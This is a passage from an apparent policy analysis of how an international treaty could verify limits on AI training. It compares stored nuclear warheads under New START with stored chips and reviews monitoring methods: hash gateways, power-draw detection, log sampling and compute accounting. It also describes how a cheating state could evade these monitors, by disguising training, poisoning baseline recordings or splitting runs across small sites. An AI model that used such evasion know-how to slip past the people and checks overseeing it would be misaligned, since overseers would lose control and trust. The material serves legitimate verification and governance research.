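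Stored warheads also make up for a lack of factories. A modern warhead needs a plutonium core, or pit. Congress told the nuclear weapons agency to be able to make at least 80 a year by 2030, but the agency admitted in 2021 that it would miss that target. Even at 80 a year, replacing the 1,930 warheads in storage would take about 24 years, so a government that destroyed its reserve could not quickly rebuild it.

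Dismantling a warhead doesn't necessarily destroy its core. Workers at the Pantex plant in Texas take warheads apart and store some of the components, including thousands of plutonium cores. Other components go into new weapons, such as the B61-12 and B61-13 bombs, which contain modified nuclear assemblies from older B61s. A warhead can therefore leave the stockpile while its most important part stays available. Getting rid of the plutonium is a separate problem, which the United States and Russia tried to solve in another agreement.

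### Russia's reserve

Russia has fewer long-range warheads in storage than the United States. Kristensen and colleagues, using a figure from a 2023 analysis, say that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent. By their 2026 estimates, loading all 810 stored long-range warheads would increase the deployed arsenal by only 45 percent, so the 60 percent figure looks somewhat high.

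How quickly Russia could deploy warheads it has already built would depend on the type of launcher. It could arm its bombers within hours or days, but fully loading its submarines could take months, and changing the number of warheads on every land-based missile could take several years.

New START never covered Russia's shorter-range warheads, and outsiders know much less about them. For several years, American intelligence put their number at between 1,000 and 2,000. In March 2026, the US military put it at "up to 2,000", and Kristensen and colleagues revised their estimate to 1,794, with little confidence. The size of a stockpile that no treaty counts can remain uncertain by hundreds of warheads, even after decades of spying.

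### The converted bombers and launch tubes

New START also let a country stop counting a launcher if it made the launcher unable to deliver nuclear weapons. According to The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt*, the Air Force modified 41 B-52H bombers this way, and the Navy sealed four missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines, 56 in all.

The United States could not have met the limit without these conversions. US State Department figures from the treaty period list 454 launchers for land-based missiles, 280 submarine tubes and 66 nuclear bombers, for a total of 800. If the converted bombers and tubes had still counted, the total would have been 897.

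In October 2018, Russia's foreign ministry said it "can't confirm" that the United States was within the limits (Jersey Evening Post, *Russia challenges US compliance with nuclear arms treaty* (2018)). In a later letter to members of Congress, Russia said it had been unable to verify the conversion of some of the bombers or, since 2015, to corroborate the conversion of the tubes (*Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019)).

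*New START controversies* (2018), a post on a website about Russia's nuclear forces, sided with Russia on the tubes. Its author understood that the United States didn't dispute that the conversion was reversible. A tube could hold a missile again if someone unbolted a cover and replaced the gas generator that ejects the missile, though this is not trivial. The author therefore thought the tubes should count as unused launchers, and that the Navy should "pour concrete in them or do something similar" if it wanted to exclude them.

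The United States replied that the two governments had already worked out a transparency measure, which only required Russian inspectors to visit the submarine launchers. Mallory Stewart, a State Department official, said after Russia's invasion of Ukraine that the inspectors had several ways to travel to the United States despite the sanctions, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 27 No. 09*.

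This was a good answer to the complaint about verification, because an inspector can confirm that a sealed tube can't launch a missile today. But a visit wouldn't have settled how quickly the Navy could restore the tube, or whether that speed should have mattered under the treaty. The two governments had not agreed on how hard a conversion should be to reverse, so each could claim to be following the rules.

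Later events supported Russia's suspicion about the bombers. A US defence law authorised the Air Force to make the conventional B-52s nuclear-capable again within 30 days of the treaty's expiry. According to Kristensen and colleagues, an official from the B-52 programme said in August 2024 that the Air Force could meet that timetable and that the work would be "relatively easy". The job involves wiring, connection boxes and switches for the nuclear codes, according to the Italian newspaper Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*. Thirty of the 76 B-52Hs now in service are conventional-only. The treaty's figure of 41 probably included some in long-term storage.

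### After the treaty expired

New START expired in early February 2026. President Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year, but the US administration refused and called the treaty a "bad deal". Russian officials then said Russia would keep to the limits anyway, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Kristensen and colleagues add that without the treaty's data exchanges, outside estimates of Russia's forces will become less reliable.

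The same month, the US Air Force's nuclear command said it was ready, if ordered, to put more warheads on Minuteman III missiles and restore the nuclear role of every B-52. *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52*, from the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, noted that the US had not officially decided to expand the force, and that Congress had permitted the bomber conversions but not required them. The missiles would have to be modified to carry several warheads each, and it was unclear how long that would take.

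Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the Navy had begun loading more missiles onto some submarines. It called them ICBMs, which are land-based, so it is weak evidence that the Navy had reopened the sealed tubes. In late October, Balzer's *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (2026) still argued that the administration "would be right to upload warheads", which suggests that the administration hadn't yet done so on a large scale. Cook's *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit* (2026) reported that by 18 November the White House had said nuclear limits would come up when President Trump met the Russian and Chinese leaders.

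A large build-up wouldn't require new warheads. Shortly before the treaty expired, Knox estimated in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) that the two countries could field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. The American figures fit this, since about 1,370 warheads are on missiles and estimates assign up to 2,720 to those missiles.

### For and against keeping a reserve

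A reserve can make deeper cuts acceptable. A government without one will want to keep many weapons deployed, in case its rival cheats or one of its own warhead types fails. If it can return stored weapons to service, it can deploy fewer. The 1994 policy followed this reasoning, and American deployed forces shrank a great deal afterwards. That doesn't prove that the reserve made the cuts possible, since the Cold War had ended and Russia was cutting too.

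The drawback of keeping a reserve is that the rival has to plan for it too. In early 2026, the United States had about 1,670 deployed long-range warheads and Russia had 1,796. If both countries loaded everything available for their missiles and Russia also used its stored bomber weapons, the United States would have about 3,020 and Russia about 2,606. Counting the reserves therefore turns a small Russian lead into an American lead of about 400. Russia might respond by keeping more warheads in storage, which would give American planners a reason to do the same.

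### What carries over to stored chips

Stored chips would give a country some insurance against cheating. A rival that secretly started the example training run with 100,000 hidden chips would need 145 days to finish it. A country with a million chips sealed in their racks would still finish first if it discovered the project within about 100 days.

But finishing first would do little to reassure governments that fear the race itself. A second dangerous AI doesn't make the first one safer, whereas extra warheads can help restore deterrence, because a government that fears retaliation has a reason not to use its own warheads.

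The argument against reserves is stronger for chips than for warheads. If two countries each run 100,000 chips and store 900,000, each has to plan for a rival with a million. They would also have less warning, because sealed chips could be running again within weeks, while Russia might need years to load all its land-based missiles.

A limit like New START's cap on unused launchers could partly remedy this. A stored chip needs a data centre with power, cooling and network links, just as a stored warhead needs a launcher. An agreement could limit how much of that capacity may stand empty, so that a country would have to build new sites, which is fairly visible, before it could use its whole reserve. The limit would be harder to apply than a cap on missile silos, because data centres also do ordinary computing, and a country could clear out that work to make room for its stored chips.

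The dispute over the submarine tubes is a warning for any agreement that allows sealed or altered chips. The parties should decide beforehand how long it must take to undo the sealing or alteration, and let inspectors test that time on a sample. A rule that a cluster must be "incapable of training" is likely to cause the same dispute if the owner can restore the cluster in an afternoon.

Countries also need a reserve of chips less than a reserve of warheads. The United States keeps warheads partly because replacing them would take decades, whereas the world's chip factories could replace a million H100-equivalents in less than two weeks at the 2026 rate estimated earlier. As long as a country can buy from those factories, they serve as its reserve. Sealed chips become more important if the factories close.

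Nuclear weapons also last much longer than AI chips. The Minuteman III has been in service for more than five decades, although its designers planned for ten years, as Cook notes. If new chips doubled in speed every two years, a million chips that had spent six years in storage would have the computing power of only 125,000 new ones. But if the agreement also stopped the production of better chips, the stored ones would still be among the best available, and better algorithms would let them train more capable models than when they went into storage.

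An agreement could shrink the reserve over time by forbidding owners to replace old or broken chips in storage. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly barred states from renewing nerve agent awaiting destruction. New START had no such rule for warheads, and the United States and Russia are modernising their arsenals.

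## Letting chips run approved work under monitoring

Under MIRI's draft, most surplus chips could keep serving users instead of being sealed. A camera can show that a chip is still in its rack, but not whether the chip is answering customers' questions or training a banned model.

### What the owner has to prove

Suppose a country is allowed to run existing models on its declared chips but not to train new ones. It has to convince inspectors that the chips run only approved models and that nobody is changing any model's weights. It also has to show that the declared work accounts for nearly all the computing the chips did. Otherwise the country could use the unaccounted computing for a secret training run.

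Hidden data centres are a problem for every option, including this one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge a system of checks by its weakest part, because someone trying to cheat needs only one gap.

An agreement might also restrict what people do with approved models, since inference can help improve AI systems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests scanning all prompts and outputs for forbidden research. But running a model takes few chips, so the scan would have to cover nearly every cluster to give much confidence.

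### Security features in the chips

In principle, the best place to record what a chip does is inside the chip. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record which model and code the chip ran, and sign the record with a secret key so nobody could forge it. Another feature, confidential computing, would let inspectors run an agreed test on a model without seeing its weights. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic.

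These records would be nearly complete if the security held, but a government might be able to break it. Intel reported 55 flaws found in its own and AMD's versions of such technology in 2024. Engineers usually can't fix a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, so the owner might have to replace the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

H100 chips already count the operations they perform. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness, reports that these counters were meant for debugging and that anyone with access to the chip's firmware can access them. A meter that could resist tampering by a dishonest owner still needs research.

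### Devices attached to the network

Inspectors could instead attach their own devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. The gateway calculates a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original, and sends only the hash to the inspectors, while the owner keeps the data. If the inspectors later ask about a hash, the owner has to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where a computer checks it without showing it to the inspectors.

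The gateway doesn't monitor what happens inside the building, so a secret training run could go ahead there. The gateway is meant to stop the results from leaving unnoticed, but this also requires guards and cameras, because someone could carry a model out on a drive. The gateway is still a design, although Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

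Devices between the chips would reveal more, because they could record the weight changes that chips exchange during training. Baker and colleagues say the most thorough version would require redesigning the hardware around the chips. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a secure processor beside an AI chip that can compare the chip's memory with the declared work. They think engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

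### Reading the power supply

A chip's electricity use can also reveal what kind of work it is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a probe on a GPU's power cable to tell training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reached 98 percent using the chips' own readings, which a dishonest owner might falsify. In both studies, some disguises cut detection to less than half, though a second test in the first study raised it to at least 98 percent.

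Both methods learn from examples of training, so they can miss training that is disguised in an unfamiliar way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a monitor only on permitted work. He recorded the current drawn by one H200, a chip closely related to the H100, while it sat idle, processed prompts and generated text. The monitor then checked five-second stretches of current and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches differed from the permitted patterns. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

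That is a very good result for one chip running a small model. If 100,000 chips each had such a monitor with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from thousands of chips at once, which a large training run should trigger.

The method also depends on a recording that contains only normal work. If the owner secretly trains a model while the inspectors record, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to control the recording session closely.

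A meter on the whole building would be easier to install. In most large training runs, the chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference does not produce this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data. The best disguise hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute samples, but the meter still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way within a day.

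In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 percent. If the same increase applied to large runs, a million chips would need 28 to 53 days, instead of 14.5, for the example run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP. But the data-centre power readings in this study came from a simulation, and other equipment with a regular cycle can set off the alarm.

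### Inspectors and employees

Site visits and cameras, which need no new technology, would work much as they do for sealed storage. Inspectors could also look for unmetered generators, hidden power cables and signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. They would learn little about what the chips are computing, so their visits would mainly support the other checks.

Inspectors could learn more from the staff. The published credits list 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. An agreement could give such employees regular private meetings with inspectors and reward those who report violations. Baker and colleagues consider this one of the few methods governments could use at short notice, but they can't say how reliable it would be. But a government might use a small, carefully chosen team for a secret run and watch its members closely. The team would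 be even smaller if AI systems did more of the engineering.

### Re-running a sample of the work

An owner could log every job its chips run, including the model, the input and the output. Inspectors would choose some entries at random and rerun those jobs. If the approved model gives the recorded output, the entry is probably true. To keep the owner from rewriting the log after learning which entries were chosen, it should send the inspectors a hash of each entry as soon as the job finishes.

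Neither side would want to re-run the work on the other's computers. The owner fears theft of its models and customer data, and the inspectors fear rigged results. One solution is a small data centre where the inspectors supply and run the chips while the owner controls what information leaves the building. The inspectors would receive little more than a verdict on each entry. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

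The sample can be surprisingly small. If a share *p* of the entries is false and inspectors check *k* random entries, then

probability of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

If 1 percent of the entries are false, each check has a 99 percent chance of missing them. The chance that all 300 checks miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry.

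| Share of entries that are false | Random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the log. Three hundred are enough whether the log has a million entries or a billion. If inspectors check 300 new entries every day and 1 percent of entries are always false, the chance that they find no false entries in a week is less than one in a billion.

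This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false entry. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of exposing one. The inspectors must also choose entries in proportion to the computing they represent. Otherwise an owner could hide a training run in one huge false entry among a million small ones, and 300 checks would almost certainly miss it.

The most important assumption is that the log lists all the work, because checking a random sample of entries can reveal false ones but not jobs the owner left out.

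### Why the outputs may not match

When inspectors repeat the work, their outputs may differ from even an honest owner's. A chatbot usually chooses each word partly at random, so the owner has to record the starting value of the random-number generator. Rounding is harder to control. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them in that order, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

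Chips round their results as they add many numbers, so the total can depend slightly on the order of addition. That order can vary with the hardware and with how the chip divides up the work. A tiny difference in a total can change one word of an answer, which can change the rest, because each word depends on the words before it. In some models, other users' questions in the same batch can also affect the result.

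Baker and colleagues think inference can be repeated exactly. The owner would repeat whole batches, use the same rounding rules and do the arithmetic with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. But companies may have to change how they run their models. Without those changes, inspectors have to accept near matches, and a dishonest owner can exploit whatever tolerance they allow.

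### Accounting for the computing time

To find work missing from the log, inspectors can compare the declared work with what the chips could have done:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (maximum FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

The difficulty is estimating utilisation, the share of their maximum speed at which the chips run, which can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent. Suppose a data centre with 100,000 H100s declares 7.8×10²⁵ FLOP of work in 30 days. If the chips ran at 30 percent of their maximum speed, the declared work took all 72 million available chip-hours. If they ran at 40 percent, it took only 54 million, and the remaining 18 million would be enough for a secret run of 2.6×10²⁵ FLOP, which is 26 times the size at which MIRI's ban begins.

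To be safe, inspectors should assume that the owner is efficient, but then an honest owner with slow software appears to be hiding a quarter of its capacity. Power readings might narrow the range. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation a given power record allows. Taps and signed records from the chips could narrow it further, which is why most proposals combine several methods.

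### Why size helps the inspectors

Inspectors don't have to account for every chip-hour if the banned activity is large enough. Baker and colleagues concentrate on uses that occupy thousands of chips for several months, and anyone attempting one has to deceive inspectors on many chips every day. If each day's check had an independent 5 percent chance of detecting the run, the chance of detecting it within a month would be 79 percent. But if a disguise defeats the check for the same reason every day, more days of checking don't make detection more likely.

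The argument works well for the example run. If inspectors could be sure that no more than 1 percent of a country's million chips were doing secret work, those 10,000 chips would need about four years to finish the run. But they could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about three days. Checks good enough to prevent a frontier-sized run may therefore be far too weak to enforce that limit.

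Better algorithms would also weaken the argument. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same 10,000 chips could train a model as capable as the one in the example in 54 days. A larger total stock of chips would have a similar effect, since 1 percent of ten million is 100,000. Baker and colleagues accept that external monitoring works best in the early years of an agreement, when a modest monitoring error still leaves too little computing power for a dangerous training run.

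Splitting a training run among several sites might make it harder to notice. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, so inspectors would have to monitor fairly small sites and add up the unexplained chip-hours across all of them.

### How long it would take to get ready

Estimates suggest that most of the technical methods would need several years of preparation. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study led from Oxford's Martin School, judge that governments can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their summary table assumes five years. The work includes installing special verification hardware and creating a data centre that both sides trust.

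Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches but give no overall date for when they would be ready. They expect a determined state could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say most of their methods need years of research, except physical inspections and the secure processor that engineers could fit to existing chips. For meters inside chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, a total of five and a half to eight years.

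These forecasts depend on how much effort goes into the work. Research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, about the price of 130 H100s. A government that considered the matter urgent could easily spend a thousand times as much, though the equipment would still need to be tested against skilled opponents.

The 2026 experiments make power monitoring look more practical than it did when the 2025 studies appeared, but they don't yet justify relying on it. Kimpson tested one chip, and the building-level study used simulated readings. If governments signed an agreement in late 2026, they would probably have to start with cameras, visits and interviews, and switch off any chips whose use they couldn't check well enough.

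### Whether anyone would trust the monitors

Owners and inspectors could both have good reasons to distrust the monitoring equipment. An owner may fear that a device on its network copies trade secrets or could shut the data centre down. Inspectors may fear that the owner has altered the device, or that a chip maker in the owner's country has built a way to bypass it. China would have reason to doubt a security feature designed by Nvidia, as would the United States with one designed by Huawei.

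The usual remedy is to make the devices simple, publish their designs and let each side take apart a random sample. Owners could keep the devices offline and have inspectors read them on site. Cankaya and colleagues go further by avoiding any processor that both sides have to trust. In their gateway, a passive optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the owner can confirm that only the expected hashes leave the building.

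Ansari argues that inspectors' devices only need to show evidence of any tampering by the owner, as nuclear seals do, and don't have to be impossible to break into. That standard is more realistic, but it works only if inspectors check the devices often and governments agree on how to respond to a damaged one. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then investigating more closely, and if necessary pausing the cluster.

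## How inference can itself improve AI systems

Even if monitoring worked perfectly and a country's chips ran only inference, its AI systems could still improve. An unchanged model often gives better answers when it can work for longer. Developers can also train another model on its output, use its attempts at a task for reinforcement learning, or have it do AI research. These three uses eventually require some training, but sometimes so little that an agreement would allow it.

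Developers have relied on such methods much more since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when leading companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the shift in methods and the faster progress are connected.

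### Spending more computation on each answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step uses computation, and up to a point, more steps make a correct answer more likely. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues tested this on s1, a model with 32 billion weights. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Its score on a 30-problem American mathematics competition rose from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of two problems.

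A developer can also have the model answer the same question many times and take the most common answer. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1-Zero model scored 71 percent on the same competition with one answer per problem and 86.7 percent when it took the most common of 64 answers. This removed about half of the errors but used 64 times the computation.

Extra attempts help most when a computer can check the answers, as it can with many programming tasks. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, 44 independent attempts give a 99 percent chance of at least one solution. A proposal for a new drug is much harder to check, so making 44 of them helps less.

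Using more inference on each question can improve a model's answers without further training, although someone must already have trained a model that reasons well. The improvement doesn't accumulate, because the next hard question takes just as much inference. *The Closing Window* points out that if dangerous results take a great deal of inference, they may be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

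### Generating data to train another model

A developer can make the gain from extended reasoning last longer by saving the resulting answers and training another model on them. The second model can then give similar answers with less reasoning. Somala's *Ban the H20* describes a cycle in which reasoning models write training data, the data improves a base model, and developers turn the improved model into a stronger reasoning model.

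The training step can take little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with 30 billion weights on 10 billion tokens would take about 1.8×10²¹ FLOP, less than a fifth of the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. At the speed assumed for the example run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, sixteen H100s could finish this training in about 3.3 days.

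A model trained only to imitate another usually won't surpass it. To do better, the developer has to keep only the good answers, which requires a way to tell them from the bad ones. Reinforcement learning makes this sorting part of the training.

### Producing trial answers for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a batch of tasks and writes several answers to each. A program or another model scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjusted model then answers the next batch. Generating the answers is inference, and so is scoring them if a language model does it. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) describes scoring by language models as increasingly common.

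In reinforcement learning for reasoning models, generating answers often takes most of the time in each training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of about 70 percent, 85 percent and over 90 percent, and reports 49 percent in its own test, or 58 percent with longer reasoning. *RollPacker* (2025) measured 71 percent for generation, 7 percent for scoring and 22 percent for training in a run where a language model judged the answers. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generation's share exceeded 95 percent when answers could run to 32,000 tokens or more.

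These are shares of time, and the shares of FLOP look quite different. Take a model with 32 billion weights that writes 8,000 answers per step, which *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives as typical for a model that size. Suppose each answer has 8,000 tokens and the run has 1,000 steps. The model then writes 64 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight and learning from it about 6, so:

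generation = 2 × 32 billion × 64 billion ≈ 4.1×10²¹ FLOP

weight updates = 6 × 32 billion × 64 billion ≈ 1.2×10²² FLOP

Generation uses a chip much less efficiently than training does, because the chip spends most of its time fetching data from memory. Somala puts utilisation at about 10 percent for generation and 30 to 50 percent for training. The table's figures are based on 10 percent for generation and 40 percent for training, on chips capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and leave out scoring.

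| Part of the run | Share of FLOP | H100-hours | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 25 percent | 11,400 | 57 percent |
| Updating weights | 75 percent | 8,500 | 43 percent |

Many runs don't use every answer to update the model. For instance, a common method discards the answers to a question if they all get the same score. If the example run used only a quarter of its answers for updates, generating answers would take 84 percent of the chip time.

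More than half of this run would therefore look much like ordinary inference to someone measuring what each chip does. *ReFlow* (2026) notes that newer systems increasingly generate answers and update weights in parallel on separate machines, so some chips might only ever do inference. The other chips would still be training, which the monitoring methods described earlier are meant to detect.

Gholipour and colleagues explain that the run differs from ordinary inference. It uses the same software that serves customers, but it also has to record the probability of each token and load new weights after the updates. Inspectors who can check which model a chip is running would notice the weights changing. An agreement could also count the generation towards the size of a training run, so that a developer couldn't exclude it by calling it inference.

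The trial answers contain much of what a run achieves. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), Sheng, Gu and colleagues saved the answers from a 1,000-step run and trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them, without marking which were correct. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, training on the last step's answers alone, 0.1 percent of the total, recovered nearly all of the gain. On a set of logic puzzles, the original model scored 71.9 percentage points below the fully trained one, while the copy scored only 0.9 points below. A smaller model tested on school mathematics needed answers from the last 50 steps to recover most of the gain.

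Nobody has shown that this works for the largest models. If it does, most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to finding good answers, which is mostly inference, and learning from them takes little. A file of a few thousand answers could then be nearly as sensitive as the improved model's weights. Sheng and colleagues also found that answers from one model can train another.

### Running AI agents that do AI research

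An AI agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools such as a code editor and responding to the results. Agents can propose changes to an algorithm, write the code and analyse experiments while their own weights stay fixed. The experiments usually involve some training, often on a small scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a June 2026 study by Aaron Scher of MIRI, cites an analysis of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. MIRI's draft would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored and training runs ten times that size unreported.

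Other ideas work in small tests but fail at scale, so researchers need larger experiments to find out which to keep. A better algorithm also needs a training run to produce a better model, and that run may be banned. In the meantime, unused improvements would pile up, which is the dry tinder Davidson worries about.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on how much of its research is done by AI agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude either led or collaborated with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured. About 30,000 agents were working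 at any one time on the most-used internal platform. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. In November it estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

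Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Making researchers faster speeds up progress by a smaller factor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the rate of progress. Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Naam argues from OpenAI and Google data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on benchmarks suggest.

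A country that obeyed a training ban would probably gain less from agents than Anthropic did. The company finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so its agents kept improving, and it could run any experiment they proposed. Under a ban, the agents would stay as they were and many large experiments would be illegal.

Even so, the METR estimate weakens the case for leaving inference on existing models unchecked. *The Closing Window* would leave it unchecked only for models that are not catastrophically dangerous, and it counts models that can substantially help to develop dangerous ones as catastrophically dangerous themselves. By late 2026, the best models may already have met that definition. If so, inspectors would have to check, from the first day of an agreement, what people use inference for.

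### How far an unchanged foundation can take developers

Developers first pretrain a model, which means training it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities, while prompting and reinforcement learning bring them out. If he is right, a ban on large pretraining runs would limit what the other methods can achieve.

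That ceiling could still be high. The same post charts how well OpenAI's models predict text they haven't seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the chart as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If that is right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from longer reasoning. The models may divide text into tokens differently, which would make their scores hard to compare. Still, an agreement that permitted those methods could leave room for a lot of progress.

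### Approved models and caps on computation

An agreement could let monitored chips run only approved models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* leans towards a list of approved models over a list of forbidden ones, because it is hard to show that a given model can't do AI research. A list of approved models would also block ordinary reinforcement learning on those chips, because each update changes the model that generates the answers, and the new versions wouldn't be on the list.

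An owner could still use an approved model to write training data or, if it was capable enough, to do research. The chips would also have to prove which model they were running. The closest precedent is copy protection for films and software, which has a poor record.

A cap on computation per task would target long reasoning and agents that work for days. None of the 28 measures in Scher's study is such a cap. It would be hard to define a task. If each request could use at most 100,000 tokens, for example, a customer could split a 10-million-token project into 100 requests, each starting from notes on the one before. To enforce the cap, providers would have to work out which requests belong together, which would require looking at what their customers are doing. Limiting each customer's total would be simpler, but it would affect a large hospital more than a small research team.

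### Reviewing what people use inference for

Many AI companies already use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to catch forbidden uses of their models. Scher expects that adding AI research to the forbidden uses would be easy, but that proving to foreign inspectors that a company reviews everything would be much harder. Users might also disguise their requests, and AI research can look like ordinary programming.

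According to Mint, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its own agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of the most serious cases a week reached a person. A company that wants to supervise its own agents can evidently do so on a large scale, but inspectors under an agreement would have to rely on companies and governments that might prefer the review to fail.

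Reaching enough clusters is a harder problem. The review Scher describes would have to cover nearly all of them, because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window*.

If 1 percent of a country's million chips escaped review, those 10,000 chips would need years to complete the example training run. But in groups of 16, they could run 625 copies of a leading open model, each of which could serve several agents at once. MIRI's draft doesn't require owners to declare groups that small, so content review would need a much lower limit on unmonitored hardware. Finding all such clusters may be impossible, since Scher knows of no method that could reliably locate every cluster of about eight H100s.

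Content review would also intrude on far more people than a training ban would. People ask chatbots about illnesses and divorces, and companies share unpublished code with them. Business Today reports that Anthropic's second monitoring system flagged one or two records in every thousand. At that rate, monitoring a public service with a billion conversations a day would flag one to two million a day.

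Classifier software could check most conversations without showing them to anyone, and confidential computing might let inspectors confirm that the classifier ran without reading the text themselves. But whoever controls the classifier decides what it looks for, so a government could add political dissent to the forbidden subjects. The better the system hid conversations from inspectors, the harder this would be for them to notice. Scher names political repression, surveillance overreach and the suppression of legitimate research as major risks.

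Whether reading everyone's conversations is justified depends on how much the permitted models can contribute to AI research. It would be hard to justify for models that contribute little, so the parties could approve only older models of that kind. Customers would lose access to the best models but keep their conversations private, and inspectors would only have to check which model was running.

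### Restricting the research itself

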